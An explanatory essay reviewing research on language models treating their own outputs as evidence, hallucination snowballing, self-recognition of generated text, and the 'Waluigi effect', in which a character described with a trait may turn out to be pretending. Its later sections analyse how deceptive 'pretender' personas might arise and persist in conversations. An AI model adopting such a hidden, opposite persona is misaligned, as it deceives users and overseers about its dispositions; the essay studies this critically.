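Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of many such games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

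Both lessons are correct while the expert plays. Suppose the model plays instead, by imitating the expert. It picks a box at random, say box 1. In the records, box 1 always held the prize when someone opened it, so the model becomes certain that it will find the prize, though the true chance is still one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2.

In the records, the prize's location determined the choice, so the choice revealed the location. The model's random pick has no such connection to the prize. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action (which box to open) and o the outcome (prize or frog). Someone who watches the expert should update by conditioning:

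P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

A player who chose the box without knowing θ should update by intervening:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1, and do(a) marks an action the player chose. The formula with do(a) drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. It keeps the term for the outcome, so a player who opens the box and finds a frog still learns where the prize is.

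The error occurs even when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, a model that conditions on its own random pick assigns a 90% probability to that box being right, when it should assign 50%.

Feedback does not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player choosing among five slot machines for 20 rounds. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert being imitated chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs with conditioning, the player settled on the best machine in one and mostly played a worse machine in the other two. In three runs with intervening, it came to favour the best machine every time.

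Six runs are only an illustration, but the result follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the player tries machine 3 and it pays nothing. This is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as it would be if machine 1 were, so the odds of machine 3 against machine 1 should fall to a third of their previous value. But the expert would pick machine 3 six times as often if machine 3 were the best than if machine 1 were. A player that counts its own pick as evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3, doubling them each time it tries machine 3 and gets nothing.

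### Why fiction is safe

In a story, the text determines the facts. If a sampled story puts a key under the doormat, the key is there, and later chapters should be consistent with that. Similarly, Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening one of the boxes caused the prize to be in it, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer.

When the author is invented, settling on one is harmless for the same reason. If a model samples a review of an imaginary kettle, there is no real customer to be wrong about, so the model's only possible mistake about the customer is to contradict what it has already written.

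A model writing a review of a real kettle might sample the words "it boils a litre in ninety seconds". Someone who writes that has probably timed it, so the model then gives more weight to an author who has used the kettle. That author would go on to recommend it with confidence, so the model becomes more likely to do the same, even though nobody has checked how fast the kettle boils.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the model starts with a 40% chance that Maxwell is the author, and that people discussing a paper name Maxwell 95% of the time if he wrote it and 2% of the time if someone else did. If a person writes "Maxwell", the chance should rise to 97%. If the model samples the name itself, the chance should stay at 40%,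 but a model that conditions on its own words will continue as if it were 97%.

The error matters most when the prompt doesn't establish the fact. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, that page already identifies the author, so the model's own answer barely raises the probability it assigns to that author.

### The padlock game

Douglas and colleagues tested a possible fix in a game with a padlock of 15 switches. Each switch has two positions, the player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The code for the first ten switches was the same in every game, and the code for the last five changed at random. The researchers trained a small Transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The model could learn the code for the first ten switches but had no way of knowing the code for the last five.

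Experts flip only the switches that need flipping, so the lock opens as soon as they finish. The model guessed the last switches but still predicted that the lock would open. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. A score of 0 means the two agree. A model that predicted certain success when the true chance was 1 in 4 would score 1.386.

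| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Training on its own games made the model's expectations much more accurate but hardly improved its play, since it still did not know the last five positions. The improvement depended on the labels, because Douglas and colleagues marked each of the model's games as a failure if the lock had stayed shut. In the notation of the box game, expert records teach the model that the chance of an outcome is

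P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ) · P(a | θ) / P(a)

In the model's own games, its actions do not depend on θ, so P(a | θ) equals P(a) and the two cancel:

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ)

Treating the actions as interventions gives this prediction. The model learns to make it through ordinary training, and nobody has to label which actions were its own.

Text without outcomes would not have this effect. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's writing goes back into its training data, the model will only confirm its own delusions. A thousand generated pages that name Maxwell contain no more information about the paper than one page does. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, may reduce self-delusion. They did not test this, and ratings can correct only the errors that raters notice.

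They also describe a related error about the author's skill. In a game where each player plays three cards, playing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. When players choose cards at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond later played another suit and lost. A model that imitates these winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It chooses its first card as if a weaker player would finish the game, although it would play the remaining diamonds correctly if it started with one.

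Training a model on its own games of noughts and crosses raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and played to win, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw. However, the measured mismatch between the imitated players and the model's own play did not fall steadily, so the better score is weak evidence that this error had gone. Both experiments used small models and artificial games, and neither tested a language model writing prose.

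### Errors that lead to more errors

Some evidence about ordinary text comes from chat models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

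Zhang and colleagues tested models on 500 questions each about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of GPT-4's, so the models usually gave an answer before any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17%. In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims from its own explanations, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. A chat version of Llama 2, which Zhang and colleagues added in 2024, rejected 94%.

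Self-delusion would explain this pattern. People who write that a number is not prime usually know a factor, so a model that has guessed "No" goes on to give one. But the recognition figures may be too high. The follow-up questions were about whether false claims were true, so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well even if it couldn't recognize false claims. Some of the models in the number-guessing experiment by Huang and colleagues did tend to answer "no".

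Asking the models to reason step by step removed the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others, but it did not help once the reasoning contained a mistake. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of snowballing, which involves associations between sequences of words rather than authors. A false statement in the text strengthens the association with further false statements, just as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. Zhang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because their experiments did not vary who appeared to have made the first mistake.

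A study on the web forum LessWrong did vary this, by accident. The experimenter had predicted in *pre registering a study* that wrong answers in a conversation would lead to more wrong answers, and that describing the model as highly intelligent would strengthen the effect. *research report incorrectness cascades corrected* gives the results for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experimenter wrote conversations in which the assistant gave up to ten wrong answers to simple questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, and then asked the model another question.

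With most of the ten instructions tested, two earlier errors had little effect, but after ten errors the model got about 70% of new answers wrong. When the instruction told the model to be as correct or incorrect as before, or to choose between being a truthful "Luigi" and an untruthful "Waluigi", it got over 90% wrong after four errors. Claiming an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 did not significantly change the effect.

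The first version of the experiment had a bug that labelled the earlier wrong answers as messages from "system", the label for a developer's instructions, instead of "assistant". *i was wrong simulator theory is real* reports that the effect almost disappeared in this version. Unless the instruction told the model to answer incorrectly, fewer than 15% of its new answers were wrong, however many errors came before. Both versions used the same wrong answers, so associations between the words in them cannot explain the difference, and the speaker's label must matter. This may simply be because chat models learn to continue the assistant's side of a conversation, and the faulty version contained no earlier assistant answers to continue.

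This effect also differs from snowballing in what the model appears to infer about the speaker. In the prime number example, the model continues as if the speaker knew the answer, whereas in the apples example it continues as if the speaker were unreliable and makes new mistakes on unrelated questions. A single accidental error could support either inference, and both lead to more errors.

In the LessWrong study, the experimenter supplied the errors, so the study did not show a cascade, in which a model's own errors accumulate. One commenter also objected to its use of a chat model, and its author conceded that other theories could explain the result. In an earlier test by Burns, Ye and colleagues, which the report cites, most models were robust to false answers placed before a question.

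*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied errors that models had made themselves, by checking the claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one was 74% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger, so an error raised the chance for the next claim to about 80% and 50%, respectively.

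The title is therefore somewhat misleading, since the larger model was more accurate even straight after an error. The correlation also does not prove that one error caused the next. Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics the model knows nothing about. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so errors would cluster there anyway.

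He also tried to stop the errors as they happened. Whenever a model's predictions differed too much from a stronger model's, he reduced the spread of their disagreement over possible next tokens while keeping the average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is better evidence of a causal chain, but he used the stronger model's probabilities to choose words, so some of that model's knowledge may have entered the answers. The study is a preprint by a single author, and other researchers would need to repeat the intervention.

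One of Chakrabarti's measurements closely resembles the box game. A model's uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and then halved within a token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Part of the fall in uncertainty is ordinary, because once a model has written the start of a name, the rest is easy to predict.

### Can a model recognise its own words?

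To intervene on its own words, a model must be able to distinguish them from words it reads, but a plain sequence of tokens doesn't mark the difference. Ortega and colleagues suggest using two different symbols for each word, one for when the model reads it and one for when the model chooses it. Three tokens with two possible values each would then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, and training would have to cover them all.

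Assistant training seems to give models some of this information without such a scheme. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and four other chat models read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about each next token. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the Instruct version's answers as on the other models' answers.

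G. and Lindsey report entropy three to four times lower on self-generated text overall. Some of their comparisons also change the kind of text, for instance by setting chat answers against web pages. Where all the models answered the same prompts, the gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

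A model can have low entropy on its own text without recognising that it wrote it. A model usually expects the words it writes, and G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising words make it less uncertain about what follows. When they altered the network's activations to represent greater surprise, entropy rose. Even a base model became more certain as it wrote when sampled at a low temperature, but not at a temperature of 1.

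A more direct test asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, the prompt asked it to think of a food, and the experimenters began its answer with "Haggis is". In the five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that the opening was not its own. G. and Lindsey then replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question about haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth. The model apparently compares the answer with what the question prepared it to write. So it can detect an opening that departs from its plan, but an inserted guess that it might well have made itself should be harder to detect.

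*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tested Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on text from outside the current conversation and found a similar limit. As the default assistant, the model had an 85% to 88% probability of saying it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and it almost never claimed human ones. But it claimed summaries from a base model and from other chat models about as readily as its own, so it was recognising a style more than its own work.

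The experiment then had a model summarise 30 articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model judged, as each persona and as the default assistant, whether it had written each summary. On average, a persona claimed its own summaries with a probability of 78%. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30%. As the assistant, the model claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's, although it had written both.

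For the more distinctive personas, the best predictor of whether the model claimed a text as its own was how much less uncertain it was about the text in that role than as the assistant. The paper's interpretation is that the model compares two possible authors, the persona and the assistant, but a correlation does not show that the network performs this comparison. Low uncertainty alone is not enough for the model to claim a text. The model predicted famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very well but did not claim them.

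In the paper's token-by-token test, role-played answers had higher surprise under an assistant prompt than under the original role prompt, which also suggests that recognition depends on the current role. However, the first token had a surprise of 15 to 22 nats even under the original prompt, which means a probability below 1 in 3 million. A model should almost never sample such a token, so the value may come from a formatting or alignment error and needs checking. It would also inflate the early averages, which include the first token.

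None of these tests shows that a model discounts its own guesses once it recognises them. The LessWrong study suggests the opposite, since wrong answers influenced the model more when they were labelled as the assistant's. But the experimenter had written those answers, and a model that could detect this might have treated them differently from its own errors.

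## Why might describing a character make its opposite more likely?

The names "Luigi" and "Waluigi" in the LessWrong study come from *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Cleo Nardo published in early March 2023. In Nintendo's Mario games, Luigi is a hero and Waluigi is his spiteful rival. The essay defines the effect as follows: training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the opposite property out of the model. Nardo writes that several people had already noticed the effect.

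The essay makes three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Giving a character some trait makes the opposite trait easier to reach.
- A character that has flipped to the opposite stays flipped.
- Training with human feedback does not remove the characters that could flip.

The definition mentions training, but prompts alone are enough to test the first claim because Nardo treats both prompting and training as ways of selecting a character.

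### The man who says he hates croissants

Nardo's main example is a prompt for a chatbot that hates croissants. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees and jeers at France. She then tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and he replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question to Bob follows this exchange.

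A reader who found this exchange on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob is lying. People rarely tell another person what that person hates, so the scene suggests a tyranny in which Bob has to hide his love of croissants and may later rebel. But Bob could also be sincere, perhaps in a romantic comedy or an advertisement. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the pretending Bob a waluigi. Both would speak the lines in the prompt, so a model that follows Bayes' rule gives some weight to each.

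How much weight the model gives to the sincere hater and to the pretender depends on the texts it learned from. The numbers in this table are invented, based on the assumption that pretenders declare their hatred of croissants more often than sincere haters do because pretenders have more need to.

| | Open croissant lover | Sincere hater | Pretender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per million | 989 | 10 | 1 |
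| Chance of making the declaration | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight after the declaration | 0% | 67% | 33% |

The declaration raises the pretender's weight from one in a million to one in three. It also makes the sincere hater the most likely character, as the prompt's author wanted.

Whether a love of croissants has become more likely depends on the comparison. Its probability is now 33%, which is higher than the share of all documents that contain a croissant lover of either kind (about 0.1%) but lower than the share among documents with an opinion on croissants (99%). The same ambiguity affects experiments on forbidden words.

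Nardo expresses the claim as a comparison of complexities:

K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something, and ≪ means "is much less than". The left side is the length of the extra program needed to specify the waluigi for someone who already has the luigi. Nardo suspects that another measure, "semiotic complexity", suits language models better:

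S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the weight that the model gives to character x. One character cannot be both sincere and pretending, so "given the luigi" has to mean "given a prompt that describes the luigi". In the croissant example, the prompt cuts the pretender's complexity from about 20 bits to 1.6, so the inequality holds comfortably. But the sincere hater's complexity also falls, from 16.6 bits to 0.6. The inequality can therefore hold for a prompt that works well.

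Comparing the two characters is more informative. In the example, pretenders make the declaration five times as often as sincere haters, so it raises the odds of a pretender against a sincere hater from 1:10 to 1:2. Suppose Bob had said only that he didn't much like croissants. If both kinds of character say this equally often, the odds would have stayed at 1:10.

### Rules, signs and antagonists

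Nardo offers three explanations of the effect and regards them as one explanation in different words, but they lead to different predictions about who will show the opposite trait.

One explanation is that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. If a forum banned discussion of pink elephants, a newcomer would guess that its members had discussed them before and would do so again. Similarly, a law against motorbike gangs suggests that the country has some. Nardo argues that a model learns this pattern and extends it to rules it has never seen.

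But many texts state rules that people keep. Recipes warn cooks not to open the oven, and exam papers tell candidates not to write in the margin, usually without going on to describe someone doing so. Strict forum moderators may delete posts that break the rules before anyone collects the pages as training data. The argument needs an estimate of how often texts that state a rule later contain a violation of it, and the essay gives only examples. Even on the pink elephant forum, members may discuss elephants less after the ban than before it, though still more than people do elsewhere.

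The explanation based on complexity is that once a character has been specified, its opposite takes little extra information to specify. Nardo pictures a character as a list of traits with a number for each. ChatGPT's might include +0.8 for polite, −0.7 for racist and −0.2 for deceitful. Most of the information is in concepts such as politeness, while a plus or minus sign takes a single bit. Someone who has specified a luigi can therefore get the waluigi by changing a few signs.

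This argument works better for a user who asks for the opposite than for a character that flips unprompted. After a page describing a fussy Belgian detective, a user can reuse the whole page with the short request "now do the opposite." The probability of an unprompted flip depends instead on how often characters in texts turn out to be pretending. If a flip added one bit of semiotic complexity, the waluigi would be half as likely as the luigi. If texts contain one pretender for every thousand sincere characters, the flip adds about ten bits, however short the instruction to change a sign. Nardo acknowledges that the formal connection between the two kinds of complexity is still unclear.

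Many characters also have no single opposite. The opposite of a good family doctor might be a careless doctor, a quack, a poisoner or a patient. If a character has five traits, each positive or negative, there are 31 ways to flip at least one, and only one of them flips all five. If the extra probability is spread over many such characters, a developer worried about a flip does not know which one to look for.

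The argument about signs applies mainly to elaborate characters, because simple traits are already easy to specify. A base model has learned what "rude" means, and one word is enough to ask for it, so describing a polite character first makes a rude one hardly any easier to specify. The rules and the antagonists could still make rudeness more likely.

A character can become more likely without becoming more competent. Telling a chatbot never to give tax advice might make it more likely to play someone who gives it, but the advice could still be useless. None of the explanations shows that describing a luigi more carefully would make its waluigi more capable.

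The last explanation is that stories pair heroes with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, love dogs and want a family, while Cruella de Vil is cruel, hates dogs and wants fur. Nardo points out that a reader who has met the couple can guess what their enemy will be like, and a language model trained on many such stories can do the same.

But Cruella's arrival doesn't turn Roger into a dog-hater. The pattern makes it more likely that some character in the text will have the opposite traits, and in a chat that character might be the user. A commenter on the essay mentions another common plot, from *Green Eggs and Ham*, in which a character refuses a dish for most of the book, then tries it and likes it. His refusal was sincere and he changed his mind, so he isn't a waluigi. In a transcript, a pretender, an antagonist and a convert could all look like the same effect,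 although each would need a different remedy.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical version of the effect. They treat a model as a set of components and multiply the components' probabilities instead of averaging them:

P(x) ∝ P₁(x)^β₁ · P₂(x)^β₂ · …

The exponents β add up to 1 and determine how strongly each component influences the result. Suppose the luigi's exponent rises by a small amount δ, but the model's overall predictions change by no more than ε on a logarithmic scale. Suppose too that no component that agrees with the luigi loses influence, and that the only opposing component is the luigi's exact mirror image. Then, apart from small corrections, the opposing component's exponent must rise by at least

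δ − ε / v

where v measures how strongly the luigi's preferences differ across outcomes. With δ at 0.1, v at 1 and ε at 0.02, the opposing exponent rises by at least 0.08. The reasoning resembles that of someone watching a cart. If one person pushes harder and the cart hardly moves, somebody else must be pushing back.

The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the model's behaviour hardly changes. People usually describe a character in order to change the behaviour, and if it does change, the opposite character need not become more likely. Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for parts of their mathematical model, and they do not claim to have found such parts in a real network.

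### When praise backfires

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* also discusses prompts that praise a character to get better answers from it. One describes Alice as a smart, honest assistant sitting in Oxford's Bodleian Library with instant access to an online encyclopaedia. Such praise should help, since people described this way usually answer correctly. The "Professor Smith" test that Andreas cites supports this, and it also counts against any strong form of the Waluigi effect, since describing a reliable character made unreliable answers less common.

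Nardo expects the opposite result from extravagant praise. In another prompt, Jane has "9000 IQ", a computer with unlimited power, and perfect honesty. Nobody writes this about a real person, so the text is probably fiction, and probably bad fiction. In bad fiction, supposed geniuses often make stupid mistakes because the plot requires them to. The praise therefore shifts probability from people who are actually clever to characters the narrator merely calls clever.

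Suppose clever people answer 90% of questions correctly and fictional geniuses answer 50% correctly. If, after modest praise, the model gives an 80% probability that the writer is a clever person and 20% that the writer is a fictional genius, it should get 82% of questions right. If the claim about Jane's IQ reduces the probability of a clever person to 10% and raises that of a fictional genius to 90%, it should get 54% right.

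*i was wrong simulator theory is real* reports that, in the LessWrong study, claims of a high IQ did not make earlier wrong answers more likely to lead to new ones. This is only weak evidence against Nardo's argument, because the study measured how praise changed the effect of earlier errors, and it used a chat model, which may not read such an instruction as the opening of a story.

Someone writing a prompt might try to make Jane's story believable by adding that it is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". Nardo answers with a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, usually translated as "there is no outside-text". Readers normally trust the blurb or preface of a novel to describe the book truthfully, even though the story is invented. A prompt has no separate part that the model can trust in this way. The added sentence is part of the same text as the claim about Jane's IQ,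 and both are evidence about whether that text is fiction. Honest reference works seldom insist that they are "super-duper" true, so the added sentence may even make fiction more likely.

Some statements about a text's reliability can still be useful. A dry, encyclopaedia-style heading can help, whether or not it contains a promise to be truthful, because such headings mostly appear above factual articles and so are evidence about the kind of document.

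One commenter on the essay suggested creating a token that never occurs on the internet and training the model to expect only true statements after it. The token would have no history in fiction, but the model would learn its meaning entirely from the training examples, and people can only choose examples they can check. The model might learn that the token means "true" or that it means "what the people who checked believed", and these meanings would lead to different answers on the questions that nobody could check.

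### What happens when a prompt forbids a word?

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway, which psychologists call ironic rebound. In several experiments, researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models by forbidding a word or topic and checking whether it still appears. A positive result could come from priming, the tendency of words that have just appeared in a text to recur, which is a much simpler explanation than a rebellious character.

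Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, wrote conversations that led naturally towards a topic, then had chat models produce the next reply with and without an instruction to avoid that topic. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the topic.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave models 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using other words printed on the card. They showed the models the cards with and without the list of forbidden words.

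| Study | Model | Failures without the ban | Failures with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| Castricato and colleagues | OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Castricato and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| Castricato and colleagues | GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| Candussio and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 66% | 9% |
| Candussio and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 75% | 28% |

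The ban increased failures in only one of the six cases, by 3 percentage points. That rise may come partly from the scoring, because the judge counted any direct or indirect mention. A model that politely declined to discuss American universities could fail for naming them. After Castricato and colleagues trained the two OpenHermes models on examples of avoiding a named topic, the ban cut their failure rates to 17% and 15%.

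In the Taboo experiment, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 97% of cards when it could reason before answering. Candussio and colleagues also tried to stop Gemma from using the forbidden words without naming them, by altering the activations associated with those words. This produced acceptable descriptions for only 56% of cards, compared with 91% when the prompt listed the words. If naming a word strongly encouraged a model to use it, listing the words should have worked less well than altering the activations.

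A ban can make a word much less likely only if the word was likely to begin with. A Taboo player would otherwise use the forbidden words, whereas pink elephants would rarely come up even without a ban. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) covers both situations. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France, and measured the probability of that word with and without an instruction not to use it.

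The instruction to avoid a word raised that word's probability in about 16% of prompts. When the word's initial probability was at least 80%, the instruction lowered it by about 56 percentage points on average. When the initial probability was below 20%, the average change was close to zero. The probability fell slightly in most of these 1,004 prompts, but in 62 of them the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word. In those 62, the word's probability rose by an average of 41 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from how Rana chose these 62 prompts, since a word has to be probable to appear in the most likely answer. Still, telling the model to avoid an unlikely word does occasionally seem to make the word more likely.

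Rana also checked whether the network gives more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", a suspected sign of priming. This pattern occurred in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it does not distinguish between them. He suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming Paris, but he did not test this.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues report much more rebound in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025). They tested nine models, including several base models, on about 5,000 prompts that gave a topic, forbade a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler. In most of the models, the forbidden word was far more probable soon after the ban than after a long stretch of filler. GPT-OSS-20B was the main exception.

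The baseline makes this result hard to interpret. For their main measure, Mann and colleagues compared a recent ban with a distant one, assuming that a distant ban no longer has any effect. But any word is more likely to recur soon after it appears than a thousand tokens later, so "Do mention the Eiffel Tower" might produce the same curve as "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower". Showing that the ban itself makes the word more likely requires a comparison with a prompt without the ban, as in the Taboo experiment.

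These experiments tested forbidden words and topics, so they are only indirect evidence about characters. A model that outputs "Paris" after an instruction not to could be completing the sentence in the usual way, and a one-word answer is no evidence of a speaker with secret loyalties. Testing Nardo's explanation would require describing a character with a trait and counting how often the character turns out to have been pretending to have it.

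Some models also seem to misread the word "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open-source models endorsed an action 29% of the time when asked whether someone should do it, but 80% of the time when the statement was that they should not. The scoring counted disagreement with "They should NOT rob the store" as support for the robbery. A model that overlooked "NOT" would reject the robbery 71% of the time, and each rejection would be scored as an endorsement. Misreading could therefore account for most of the 80%. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a related study of moral dilemmas, notes that such tests measure stated opinions, not obedience to prohibitions. A model that misread Alice's line about croissants might produce a Bob who loves them and doesn't hide it.

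## Do characters that flip stay flipped?

In Nardo's croissant prompt, Bob either hates croissants or pretends to. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* also predicts what will happen to him in a long conversation. The argument has four steps:

1. The pretender can write any line that the sincere Bob would write, since that is what pretending involves.
2. The sincere Bob would never write some of the pretender's lines, such as praise for croissants.
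3. One line of praise therefore takes away all of the sincere Bob's weight, but no line takes away all of the pretender's.
4. Every line gives the pretender another chance to reveal himself, so he takes over any conversation that lasts long enough.

Nardo called waluigis "attractor states", but conceded in the comments that this might be the wrong term. The argument is about an absorbing state, which a random process can enter but never leave.

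### Why a flip is not inevitable

A commenter called leogao objected to the last step. A permanent change that is possible at every line may still never happen, because its chance can shrink. If the chance stayed at 1% per line, 37% of conversations would still be unflipped after 100 lines, and fewer than 1% after 500. But each line without a flip is evidence for the sincere character, which makes a flip at the next line less likely. According to leogao, the argument works only if the sincere character starts with no weight.

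Another commenter, Vivek Hebbar, gave a toy example. In it, a luigi always writes A, a waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weights. Each A halves the odds that the writer is the waluigi.

| A's so far | Weight of the waluigi | Chance that the next token is B | Share of texts that already contain a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
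| 2 | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% (1 in 1,025) | 0.05% (1 in 2,050) | 49.95% |

The chance of a B shrinks so quickly that half of all texts never contain one. This is the same result as if the program had drawn one author at the start and picked the luigi half the time. In general, the share of conversations that expose a pretender cannot exceed the pretender's starting weight, so with the invented figures for the croissant prompt, at most a third would expose Bob.

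Another comment compares the argument with an ideal Bayesian predictor that samples strings of zeros and ones. The predictor weighs two programs, one that writes only zeros and one that writes zeros and ones at random. A single 1 permanently rules out the first program, but no run of zeros completely rules out the second. If the programs start with equal weights, half of the sampled strings contain only zeros, whereas Nardo's reasoning implies that the random program should always win. After 20 zeros, the random program's weight is about 1 in a million.

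Nardo replied that the objection's maths might be right, but that a luigi's weight grows slowly and can fall again, whereas a waluigi's can jump to 100% in one token and stay there. That is true of Hebbar's example, but the jumps are rare enough for the small drops to balance them. After three A's, the waluigi's weight is 11.1%. The next token raises it to 100% in 5.6% of cases and lowers it to 5.9% in the rest, so the average is still 11.1%, as the martingale proof shows it must be.

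### When the model forgets

The proof assumes that the model takes the whole text into account, but a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. If a conversation outgrows the window, the software around the model may delete the oldest tokens. The commenters Tom Shlomi and abramdemski argued that Nardo's conclusion still holds in that case, because the evidence for the luigi can no longer accumulate without limit, so the waluigi's weight stops falling before it reaches zero.

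Shlomi gave the model in Hebbar's example a window of 10 tokens and assumed that a waluigi who has written one B writes only B from then on. Once the window is full of A's, the waluigi's weight is 1 in 1,025, and more A's will not lower it. The chance of a flip therefore stays at 1 in 2,050 per token, so a flip is eventually certain. How long it takes depends heavily on the size of the window.

| Window, in tokens | Chance of a flip at each token | Tokens until half of the unflipped texts flip |
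|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2,050 | 1,420 |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 1.5 million |
| 30 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1.5 billion |

With a window of 2,048 tokens, the number of tokens needed has more than 600 digits. In this example, forgetting matters only if the window is tiny.

Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, put a similar waluigi into a model that deletes its oldest token whenever it writes a new one. In the long run, every text in that model consists only of unfriendly tokens. Nardo also concedes that a limited window makes the weights only approximately a martingale. Suppose the window contains "311101011". The 3 is strong evidence against a source that writes only zeros and ones, but the model is about to delete the 3, so the weight of that source will predictably rise.

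Commenters on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* doubted that deletion matters much in practice. One thought that users seldom filled GPT-4's window of 32,000 tokens. Another pointed out that OpenAI's API did not delete tokens. A third noted that a chat system can keep its opening instructions and delete from the middle of the conversation. If those instructions contain a token that only luigis ever write after, the model will keep writing as a luigi however long the text becomes.

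Weaker instructions would help too. With a 10-token window, if the text the system keeps makes a luigi 1,000 times as likely as a waluigi, the chance of a flip per token falls from 1 in 2,050 to about 1 in 2 million.

A limited memory doesn't favour waluigis by itself, either. Suppose the window holds 10 tokens but the waluigi behaves as in Hebbar's original example, writing A or B with equal probability even after a B. Once a B appears, the model keeps writing A or B with equal probability until it writes ten A's in a row, which takes 2,046 tokens on average. The last B has then left the window, and the luigi has nearly all the weight again. The next B comes after another 2,050 tokens on average, so the text spends about half its time in each state, which matches the starting weights. Flips are permanent in Shlomi's version because he assumed that an exposed waluigi never writes another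 A.

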